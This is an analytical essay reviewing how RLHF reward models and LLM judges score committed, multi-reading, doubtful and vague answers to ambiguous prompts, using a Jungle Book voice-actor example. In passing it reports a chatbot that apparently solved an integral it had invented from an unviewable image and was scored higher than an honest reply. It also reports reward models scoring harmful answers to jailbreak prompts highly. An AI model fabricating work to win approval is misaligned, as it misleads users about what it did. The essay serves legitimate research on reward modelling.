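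| Clarifying question | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Holloway (main reading) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Johansson (minority reading) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Vague | about 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With all labels, the best answer comes first, although the question drops below the Holloway answer. The Holloway answer wins every comparison by 60 to 40, so with majority labels the dataset records four outright wins, which give it a Borda count of 1. The raters and their opinions are the same in both columns. Halpern and colleagues note that taking majority labels before training turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. They cite many prominent systems that use majority labels.

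A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these all-label win rates gives the two-film answer a score of about 0.92 and Holloway about 0.35. That margin of 0.57 predicts that 64% of raters will prefer the two-film answer to Holloway, but only 40% do. Five scores can't reproduce all ten win rates, so the model matches each answer's average win rate and ranks this pair in the wrong order.

Voting theorists often count this as a fault. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 although a majority prefers blue, which the paper presents as counterintuitive. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) adds that a policy fully optimised for such scores would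 always give the answer with the best average rank, even if another answer beat it in a direct vote. For the Jungle Book question, this supposed fault helps users. The two-film answer is like red because everybody finds it acceptable, while following the majority would give 40% of askers the wrong film.

However, the Borda count can favour the wrong answer. In this pool, the two-film answer scores 0.75 whatever the split, because it loses as many votes against the Holloway answer as it gains against the Johansson answer. The Holloway answer scores p. A reward model trained on all labels would therefore start to favour committing when p reaches 75%, although users would be better off with both films until p reaches 90%. If c rose to 0.4 and t to 0.5, the error would be reversed. Committing would be right from 60%, but the reward model would still favour the two-film answer up to 75%.

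The majority column is also an extreme case because it assumes that exactly three of the five raters think of the 1967 film in every comparison. If the panels of five are drawn at random, a reward model that learns the average over many such questions gives the main reading a count of only 0.68, still below the multi-reading answer's 0.75. A reward model that memorises the individual labels would always score a committed answer highest, but on about a third of the questions that answer would address the less common reading.

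The table below shows how common the main reading must be before a committed answer beats a multi-reading one in this pool.

| How we choose between the two answers | Share of people with the main reading |
|---|---|
| Average value to users (L = 0, c = 0.1) | 90% |
| Borda count, all labels | 75% |
| Borda count, majority of five random raters | about 64% |
| Borda count, majority of all raters | just over 50% |

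Majority labels shift scores in favour of answers that commit to one reading, but with panels of three to five raters the effect is weaker than the five-answer example suggests.

### Which answers are in the pool

A Borda count averages over an answer's opponents, so it depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose we replace the question and the vague answer with two paraphrases of "Sterling Holloway". The pool now has three equivalent Holloway answers, plus the two-film answer and the Johansson answer. If raters choose between the paraphrases at random, a committed answer wins even with every label kept, because each Holloway answer has a Borda count of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the two-film answer and 0.40 for the Johansson answer.

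Removing the question and the vague answer changed the winner. Every rater preferred the two-film answer to both of them, and without those wins it can't make up for losing to the Holloway answer. The duplicates didn't affect which answer won, since the counts are already 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 with one Holloway answer, one two-film answer and one Johansson answer. If the pool has w answers like the question and the vague answer, besides the three that name a performer, committing wins when p is above (w + 1)/(w + 2), which is 50% when w is 0, 67% when w is 1 and 75% when w is 2. This threshold doesn't depend on c or L, so it matches the one that is best for users only by coincidence.

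Duplicates can still matter in large numbers. In the original pool of five, the Holloway answer overtakes the two-film answer once there are eight copies of it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that under standard reward training, adding a close paraphrase of one answer can noticeably change the scores of others. In their experiment on answers to a single prompt, with language models as raters, near-copies shifted the scores of a standard reward model much more than those of a model trained with their proposed correction.

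The correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Eight copies of the Holloway answer would together count about as much as one, and the two-film answer would win again. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, developers must first decide how to measure the distance between answers. "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film" repeats most of the Holloway answer. A crude measure of text similarity could class it as another copy, even though it covers both films.

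Chatbots usually answer ambiguous prompts directly, so many real pools may consist almost entirely of committed answers to the main reading. In such a pool, the two-film answer is compared almost only with the Holloway answer, and it wins 40% of the time. The question, the vague answer and the Johansson answer also win 40% of their comparisons with the Holloway answer, because the same raters prefer all four to it. A reward model trained on this pool would score the Holloway answer highest and the other four almost equally, so it would learn hardly anything about which way of acknowledging the ambiguity is best.

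Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this kind of imbalance to construct a case where RLHF does badly. In their example, one answer appears in nearly all the comparisons, and the scores of two rarer answers depend almost entirely on how they do against it. The trained policy can't move far from its starting point, which limits it to the two rare answers, and it ends up producing the one with much lower average value.

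A vague answer can also score highest. Suppose a question has three equally common readings, and the pool contains one committed answer to each reading and one vague answer. Each rater ranks the answer to their own reading first and the vague answer second, and has no preference between the other two. The vague answer has a Borda count of 0.67 and each committed answer has 0.44, although with L = 0 any of the committed answers is worth more to users. Halpern and colleagues mention a long-standing criticism that fits this case, that the Borda rule rewards bland options nobody strongly opposes.

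Theorem 3.1 therefore predicts no fixed preference for or against hedging. The same raters can produce a reward model that favours a committed answer, a multi-reading answer or a vague one, depending on the pool and on how developers treat the labels. The fourth premise of the causal argument doesn't follow from the first three, and only measurements on real reward models can support it.

### How much users could lose

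Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to the trained policy's. A distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the value the best policy would give them. In the Jungle Book example with majority labels, the trained policy delivers 0.6 instead of 0.9, a ratio of 1.5. With all labels, there is no loss at a 60/40 split, and at 80/20 the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13.

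The worst cases are more serious. The paper assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and that raters make mistakes, more often when two answers are close in value. A parameter β sets how reliable the raters are: their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with β times the difference in value as the margin. If each rater makes just one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

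(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. For the Borda count without any limit on how far the policy may move, the paper proves an upper bound equal to the square of this number, or about 6.4. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and depending on how developers choose the comparison pairs, there may be no bound at all.

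An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion in this model. It looks for a policy whose answers do at least as well as any other policy's in direct comparisons, without using a score. It wouldn't help with the Jungle Book question, though, if raters always follow the ranking above. Halpern and colleagues explain that when one answer beats every other by majority vote, the method always gives that answer. Here it would always reply "Sterling Holloway", which is worth 0.6, although the policy could have had 0.9.

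Rater error changes this result. At β = 5, a rater who thinks of the 1967 film values the Holloway answer at 1 and the two-film answer at 0.9, and so picks Holloway only 62% of the time. A rater who thinks of the 2016 film values them at 0 and 0.9, and picks the two-film answer 99% of the time. Across all raters, 62% of the choices go to the two-film answer, so Nash learning would choose it and the majority label would usually favour it too. This happens because raters make more mistakes when they care less, so the labels carry some information about strength of preference. The case for expecting majority labels to favour commitment therefore depends on raters consistently rejecting an answer over one extra clause.

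Collecting more comparisons from each rater would also help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of rater and how common each is. One rater might prefer Holloway to the two-film answer and the two-film answer to Johansson, while another has the opposite order. Single anonymous comparisons can't reveal such patterns. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeated comparisons a ranking needs when users disagree and comparisons are expensive.

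### Whether real reward models fit the theory

Unlike the data in the theorem, real preference data has only one or two pairs per prompt. The relevant pool becomes a loose collection of answers to similar questions, and nobody can read an answer's Borda count directly from the dataset.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF does respect majority preferences under mild assumptions. The key assumption, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), is that each comparison has a single evaluator. Many datasets meet this assumption, but it makes the result less relevant to ambiguity. If one person judges a pair, the "majority" is whatever that person chose. For Holloway against the two-film answer, that would be the two-film answer 40% of the time. Over many similar prompts, these single votes add up to the same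 proportions as a dataset that keeps every label, so a reward model that generalises across prompts should end up close to the all-label counts.

The assumption that training can give each answer any score is also false. A reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so raising the score of one answer changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result needs unrestricted scores and that a linear reward model can't implement the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers it. This happens when other comparisons dominate the fit. For example, if direct answers beat long ones across most of a dataset, a simple reward model might learn to penalise length and rank the vague answer above the two-film answer, even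 though every rater prefers the two-film answer. Large reward models are more flexible than linear ones, but the survey reports that later work extended the result to richer models.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks lean towards the Borda count anyway. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained networks to predict election winners. The networks often behaved like simple scoring rules, especially Borda, even when trained on a different voting rule. But they learned from records of voters' preferences and didn't have to interpret language, so these results are only weak evidence about reward models.

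Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data. Each option was a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden coin toss determined whether options of 0.8 or more were worth twice their number or nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average value, as the theorem predicts. The test had plenty of data and a simple set of options, which is the situation the theorem describes.

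They also trained a reward model based on Meta's Llama 2 on real prompts from Anthropic's preference data. Half of the labels marked the more helpful answer and half marked the less harmful one, but the training data didn't show which criterion applied. They then gave the model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. It scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. They didn't calculate Borda counts for these answers, so the experiment shows that hidden context affects a real reward model but doesn't confirm the predicted order.

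With the original labels in this experiment, the reward model learned to judge responses by harm when the prompt tried to provoke bad behaviour, and by helpfulness otherwise. It could do this because most prompts in the harmlessness data were such attempts. To hide the criterion, the researchers had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data with the opposite criterion. A reward model could similarly learn to favour the right film when the prompt contains a clue, such as a mention of the cartoon, but "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has no such clue.

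Zhang and colleagues found large margins on disputed pairs, which suggests that real reward models can depart a lot from the idealised scores. When Borda counts are as close as 0.75 and 0.68, such a departure could easily reverse the order.

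## Whether reward models mark down expressions of doubt

The theory makes no fixed prediction about hedging, so we have to look at how real reward models score it. Three papers have measured how they score expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but I think". The papers didn't study ambiguous prompts separately, so their results are only indirect evidence about the fourth premise.

### Scores for bare openings

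In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with 30 common ways to begin a reply. Plain openings, such as "The answer is", scored 4.03 on average. Openings that stressed confidence, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and doubtful ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86.

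Every reply stopped there, before naming a capital. The reward model was trained on complete texts but was scoring fragments here, and the gaps between scores might be quite different if the replies went on to give an answer.

The reward model seems to have marked down any comment on certainty, even a confident one, and doubt most of all. Zhou and colleagues showed such openings to 25 people, who decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it 86% of the time after a plain opening, 89% after a confident one and about 10% after a doubtful one. People treated plain and confident openings almost alike, but the reward model scored the confident ones 3.2 points lower.

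In the four preference datasets behind this reward model, one of which is synthetic, doubtful wording appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic confidence was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so there was no matching preference for it.

These differences are small. If the datasets contain as many chosen texts as rejected ones, about 47% of the texts with doubtful wording were chosen. But the reward model scored plain openings 5.89 points above doubtful ones. Treated as a Bradley-Terry margin, this gap predicts that raters will prefer the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the percentages describe whole texts and the scores describe fragments. Still, training seems to have turned a slight tendency in the labels into a strong one, much as it does with a split over readings, according to the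 third premise.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty, but the datasets can't establish this because the doubtful texts may also have been worse in other ways. When they had nine chatbots answer multiple-choice questions, doubtfully worded answers were right 32% of the time and confidently worded ones 53% of the time. A rater who cared only about correctness would therefore reject many doubtful answers too. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the answer fixed and change only the wording.

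### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with numbers instead of phrases. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better answer to each prompt with a worse one. They added an instruction to state a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

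In one comparison, the two answers were identical except for the added line stating confidence. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in the benchmark. Tulu 2 DPO, a model trained directly on preference pairs whose probabilities imply a score for each answer, showed the same tendency. In another comparison, the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence. Both models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the added lines.

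Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair: the better answer with high and with low confidence, and the worse answer with high and with low confidence. The loss is

−log P(high beats low, better answer) − log P(low beats high, worse answer)

where each P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. It falls when high confidence raises the score of better answers and lowers the score of worse ones.

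The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during policy training. The developers strip the confidence line from the policy's answer, score what remains, and compute

adjusted score = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence line, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its score. If it scores 1 point below average, a stated confidence of 0.9 subtracts 0.8, while a stated confidence of 0.2 adds 0.6.

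Calibration error is the average gap between a policy's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A policy that always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B had an error of 0.17 after ordinary training, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted score. Its accuracy was 76% to 77% in all three cases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the policies were right only 10% to 12% of the time when they had to answer without writing out their working, and the error stayed at 0.80 or more.

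The two remedies probably lowered calibration error by making the policies less confident overall, not by teaching them which of their answers were wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.58 after ordinary training, and 0.56 and 0.58 with the remedies. The first remedy also has a version for training without a separate reward model. With Mistral 7B, this version cut calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.18 to 0.05 and raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.62.

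The experiment shows that a statement about confidence can change a reward model's choice even when the answer stays the same. But chatbots rarely end a reply with "Confidence: 3" unless asked, and a reward model might treat ordinary expressions of doubt differently.

### One doubtful phrase in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary expressions of doubt in complete answers, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Three of their five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose models share a training procedure but use different base language models. One of these, built on Llama 3.1 8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and the DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

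The questions came from four sources. GSM8K-MC is a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, and PlausibleQA pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers. Each question had one answer marked as correct.

If a reward model is capable of judging a question, the authors argue, it should rank four replies in this order:

1. the correct answer, stated plainly
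2. the correct answer with doubt
3. a wrong answer with doubt
4. a wrong answer, stated plainly

A small penalty for doubt is appropriate when the answer is correct. The penalty becomes a fault if it's large enough to push a correct answer below a wrong one, or if it also applies to wrong answers, where doubt should raise the score.

The table shows how often a wrong answer scored higher with an expression of doubt than without one. Ideally this would happen every time. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy when only the correct answer expresses doubt.

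| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

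Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. The Llama-based Skywork model dropped from about 73% to 46%, so it scored a plain wrong answer above a doubtful correct one more often than not. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was no better than chance on these questions to begin with.

Fein and colleagues write that all the models significantly favour direct wrong answers. This is true of each model's average, but on PlausibleQA the AllenAI model scored the doubtful wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. The margin of error with 738 test questions is about 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The exception disappears if we pool the four datasets because PlausibleQA supplies less than 3% of all the test questions.

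The exception looks like sensible scoring, because on PlausibleQA doubt tended to lower the scores of answers the AllenAI model rated well and raise the scores of answers it rated badly. When the model ranked the plain answers to a question correctly, it scored the correct answer higher without the doubtful phrase in 84.6% of cases, compared with 23.5% when it ranked them incorrectly. On GSM8K-MC, the same model scored the plain version higher in more than 99% of cases, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly, so the penalty for doubt can depend on the kind of question even within one reward model.

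The penalty could be for length instead of doubt, since the same paper found that the four newer models penalise length. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 25 points when the researchers expanded correct maths solutions from about 170 words to about 480. The doubtful phrase adds only seven words, so length probably accounts for little of the 22.6 points, but seven words more than double the length of a one-line reply. A neutral addition of the same length, such as "Thank you for asking this question today", would have been a useful control.

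### Removing doubt from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty without retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can think of this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If answers with and without expressions of doubt differ mainly along one direction in that space, researchers may be able to delete that direction and leave the rest intact.

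The researchers first took several hundred questions from each dataset and ran both versions of the same answer through the reward model. They recorded the activations from its last layer, averaged them separately for the doubtful and plain versions, and subtracted the plain average from the doubtful one. Scaling this difference to a length of 1 gave the direction p. For every new answer with activations h, they then computed

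h′ = h − (p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the answer lies along the direction of doubt. Subtracting that amount sets this measure to zero for every answer, and the reward model then computes its score from h′ as usual.

As a toy example, suppose there are only two activations and p is the first. A plain Holloway answer has activations (2, 3), and the doubtful version has (6, 3). The score is the second activation minus half the first, so the plain answer scores 2 and the doubtful one scores 0. After the correction, both have activations (0, 3) and score 3. The correction removes the penalty but keeps the effect of anything the second activation represents, such as whether the name is right. If the two versions also differed in the second activation, that difference would remain.

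In the real models, the correction removed most of the penalty. Before the correction, adding a doubtful phrase to the correct answer lowered average accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points, depending on the model. Afterward, the loss was less than 2 points for every model, and DeBERTa was 3.6 points more accurate with the phrase than without it. Wrong answers with doubt now scored higher than plain wrong answers 44% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

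The reward models were still somewhat sensitive to correctness. When a model had ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the correct answer higher without an expression of doubt than with one in 56% to 77% of cases. Fein and colleagues say that every model favoured the version with doubt when its ranking had been wrong, but there are two exceptions on GSM8K-MC. The larger Qwen-based Skywork model favoured the plain version 61% of the time, and the Llama-based Skywork model did so only 51% of the time.

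The correction did little harm to the models' general performance, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1% both before and after. GPT-5.1 also rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10, in 257 RewardBench 2 pairs where the correction had changed a model's choice. The newly chosen responses averaged 3.29 and the previously chosen ones 2.40. So the direction isn't specific to the phrase "I'm not entirely sure", although the difference is modest and both averages are low.

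Removing a direction can also delete useful information. In a variation on the experiment by Leng and colleagues, the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers. They measured the correlation between the label that scored best and whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen-based Skywork model. In the Llama-based Skywork model, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because that model already scored the labels sensibly. Removing only half of the component along each direction left the correlation at 0.35.

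These results and the experiments on confidence scores are good evidence that many reward models penalise doubt about facts too much. The compared answers have the same content, so worse content can't explain the penalty.

### Does the penalty carry over to ambiguous prompts?

The experiments don't show whether reward models also penalise a chatbot for acknowledging a second reading, because the phrase they used only adds doubt about the facts to a committed answer. "If you mean the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake" instead expresses doubt about the user's intent, and it supplies a name that the Holloway answer leaves out.

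A penalty for "I'm not sure" might do users little harm when a prompt is ambiguous. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a doubtful opening. If askers of the Jungle Book question did the same, most of those who meant the 1967 film would check a name that was already right. "Assuming you mean the 1967 film" would lead only the other 40% to look it up. Doubtful words are also a poor way to convey a 60/40 split. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, reports that people have used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

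For the penalty to favour committed answers over ones that acknowledge both films, three further things would have to be true.

First, the reward model would have to treat "if you mean" like "I'm not sure". Ulmer and colleagues' examples of uncertain wording are verbs such as "think", modal verbs such as "might" and adverbs such as "probably". A conditional clause instead limits when a statement applies, without weakening the statement. But both kinds of wording may be common in the same cautious texts, and a reward model could have learned to score them alike. Ellinger and Groh counted both as hedging, so the confusion wouldn't be unusual.

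Second, the penalty would have to outweigh any credit for the added content. Fein and colleagues kept the content identical on both sides, so they didn't measure how the two balance. In the five-answer pool from the previous section, the Bradley-Terry model trained on all labels scored the two-film answer 0.57 above the Holloway answer. If we put "if you mean" before each film, only a penalty of more than 0.57 would reverse that order.

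Third, the penalty would have to apply to ambiguous prompts as it does to clear ones. We can't assume this, because the AllenAI model almost always penalised doubt on maths problems but often rewarded it on PlausibleQA. A reward model might likewise penalise "if you mean" only when the question has a single reading. To do so, it would have to detect ambiguity. The large margins that Zhang and colleagues found on disputed pairs suggest that ordinary reward models are bad at detecting disagreement, which is a related task.

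Even if all three conditions held, a policy could avoid the penalty without committing to one film. It could give the plain two-film answer, which has no doubtful or conditional wording. It could also turn a stated assumption into a plain statement, such as "In the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway voiced the snake", which still lets people who meant the other film see that the answer is not for them. A penalty on wording alone would therefore push the policy towards plainer wording. The reward model would push the policy towards a single reading only if it also marked down the second answer itself, or at least the extra length.

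The penalty appears on questions that everyone presumably reads the same way, so it can arise even when raters agree on what a prompt means. If it carries over to ambiguous prompts, it would separately lead reward models to favour committed answers, and fixing how developers merge split votes wouldn't remove it.

The remedies for doubt about facts may not suit ambiguous prompts either. The retraining method of Leng and colleagues teaches a reward model to favour high confidence on whichever answer the label marks as better. If the label follows the majority, that is the Holloway answer, so the model would learn to score "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2", although only 60% of askers wanted that name. The method uses pairs whose answers have clearly different scores, which might exclude some ambiguous prompts. But reward models often score the two answers in a disputed pair far apart too,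 so this filter could keep many of those pairs.

None of the three papers tests whether the findings about doubtful wording also apply to answers to ambiguous prompts. Researchers could test this with the same technique of changing one phrase at a time, comparing the score of the plain two-film answer with the scores of three variants: one with "if you mean" before each film, one with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" at the start, and one with a neutral phrase of similar length. They could then delete the direction of doubt from the activations. If the reward model represents the conditional wording as doubt, this should shrink the penalty for "if you mean" as well as the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure".

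They would also need a clear question for comparison, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film of The Jungle Book?" Adding "if you mean the 1967 film" to that answer tells the user nothing, so a lower score would be reasonable. If the score dropped by a similar amount on the ambiguous question, that would mean the reward model penalises the words whether or not they help the user.

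## How multi-reading answers, clarifying questions and vague answers are scored

The experiments on expressions of doubt compared two versions of the same answer. An answer that acknowledges a second reading usually differs from one that commits to a single reading in content as well as wording, so we also need to compare whole answers of different kinds. Researchers have made a few such comparisons, mostly with LLM judges.

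### Multi-reading answers and clarifying questions

Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge, scoring each reply on its own, gave answers that covered several readings of an ambiguous prompt an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions. They used the underspecified prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot shouldn't simply carry out. The replies came from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and the researchers kept only those that CoCoNot's own evaluation had accepted. GPT-4o then identified which replies gave several answers and which asked for clarification.

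Zhang and colleagues regard the gap as a bias because they consider both strategies equally valid. But even if both are valid in general, one can be better for a given prompt. In the Jungle Book example, the two-film answer was worth 0.9 and the question 0.7, so a judge that scored only value to users would also have scored the question lower. The gap would be a mistake for prompts that have many readings or need a long answer for each reading, but the averages don't separate those prompts from the rest.

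The two groups of replies may have come from different prompts. If a user writes "fix my code" and forgets to paste the code, a chatbot can only ask for it. The paper doesn't report how many replies were in each group or how long they were. GPT-4o's instructions defined a multi-reading reply as a "well-rounded statement that includes multiple perspectives", so that group may also include replies that stick to one reading of the prompt, such as a list of pros and cons.

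The main gap for the fourth premise is the lack of a score for committed answers. GPT-4o's instructions had a category for them, but the paper gives averages only for the other two. CoCoNot's filter had probably removed many committed answers anyway, since the dataset is about when not to comply. An average of 8.48 shows that this judge doesn't mark down every answer that acknowledges several readings, but not whether a committed answer would have scored higher or lower.

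### Six clarifying replies in WildBench

A second test in the same paper does compare clarifying questions with direct answers, using WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts on which an LLM judge scores the replies. To find prompts that would divide raters, the researchers used one of their reward models that predict a distribution of ratings. For each reply, they multiplied the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.16 if the model predicts that 40% of raters will give a 1 and 40% will give a 5, and close to 0 if it predicts that nearly everyone will give a 4. They averaged the products over the replies of five leading chatbots and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages.

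Eight of the 50 prompts were underspecified. On six of these, one of the chatbots asked for clarification instead of answering, and its reply lost five times. This is weak evidence, because a judge who picked winners by coin toss would produce at least five losses in six about 11% of the time. The prompts also aren't typical, because the researchers selected them for being divisive.

One of the losing replies also shows how hard such cases are to interpret. A user wanted three natural-sounding Spanish translations of a garbled and suggestive English phrase. Gemini 1.5 warned that the phrase was suggestive and asked what it meant, and the judge gave it a 2. GPT-4 Turbo also acknowledged the ambiguity, but it assumed the phrase was slang and offered three translations, and it got an 8. The judge may have marked Gemini down for asking, for the warning, or for providing no translation.

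Another of the 50 prompts linked to a picture of an integral. GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view images, asked the user to type out the integral, and scored 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image, solved an integral it may well have invented, and scored 8. Zhang and colleagues class this as a refusal rather than an ambiguity, but the two are hard to distinguish. In their instructions for sorting the CoCoNot replies, they label a request for clarification as a refusal.

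That label matters because refusals do badly with LLM judges. The judge preferred compliance on all 21 of the divisive WildBench prompts where some chatbots complied and others refused. In disputed MultiPref pairs where both answers refused a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data, refusals that flatly stated an inability to comply won 22% of comparisons, while refusals that proposed some solution won 74%. If judges treat a clarifying question as a kind of refusal, it might score better with a provisional answer attached, though nobody seems to have tested this. For example, "Sterling Holloway, if you mean the 1967 film. Or did you mean the 2016 one?" might score higher than "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film?"

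Like reward models, LLM judges fail to detect when people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge pairs of answers and measured how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where raters' preferences diverged, 73.1% of pairs where they agreed, and 42.6% of pairs that most raters had called ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%, so the judge picked a winner slightly less often when raters diverged than when they agreed.

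### The wording of the judge's question

A judge's instructions can determine whether a multi-reading answer beats a committed one. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) encountered this problem in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* when they evaluated models trained to present several perspectives. They used OP-Bench, which has 60 questions on social and political topics and opinions that real people wrote in response. The benchmark groups these people into clusters with similar views. An LLM judge predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a chatbot's reply represents each person. A cluster counts as covered if its average rating is at least 4, and the reply's score is the share of clusters covered.

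Under OP-Bench's original instructions, the judge assesses whether a person would feel that the entire reply represents their own view. Fu and colleagues say these instructions often favor a reply that takes one side over one that sets out several. They therefore asked the judge whether the reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion, and told it not to subtract points just for including other perspectives. A reply still gets only a 3 if the matching perspective is buried or diluted.

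Changing the wording of the judge's instructions could reverse the ranking of two answers without any change in the answers. In this example, the two groups of Jungle Book askers are the clusters, and the ratings are invented. Suppose that under the original instructions the judge gives the Holloway answer a 5 for people who meant the 1967 film and a 1 for the others. It gives the two-film answer a 3 for everyone, because half of it is about the wrong film. The Holloway answer then covers one of the two clusters and scores 0.5, while the two-film answer covers neither and scores 0. Under the new instructions, the two-film answer could get a 5 for everyone and score 1, and the Holloway answer would stay at 0.5.

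Fu and colleagues give no figures for the effect, so we don't know how often the original instructions favoured one-sided replies. Their change also benefits the kind of reply their own models produce, which they acknowledge. They describe the new version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the benchmark. The questions in OP-Bench are also matters of opinion, on which people disagree even when they read the question the same way.

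Instructions for human raters involve the same choice. A rater asked which reply answers their own question will pick the Holloway answer if they have the 1967 film in mind. A rater asked which reply would help anyone who might have typed the question has a reason to pick the two-film answer, provided they know about both films.

### Vague answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how trained reward models score five features of chatbot answers: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers made about 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. For each vagueness pair, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer, rewrote it to be more general, and then rewrote the general version to be specific again at roughly the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other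 so that side effects of rewriting wouldn't be mistaken for effects of vagueness.

They ran the pairs through four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). All four reward models learned from the same preference dataset, which Skywork compiled. One was the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues had tested. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

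The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, so they were no better than chance at picking the answer people preferred. The LLM judges also chose vague answers more often than people did.

The researchers set the human standard for vagueness themselves, because the questions were about research on language processing and required expertise. Based on the agreement rate they report, they were unanimous on roughly 57% of the 98 pairs with a clear majority. But they knew what the study was about, which could have made them stricter on vague answers than ordinary users would be.

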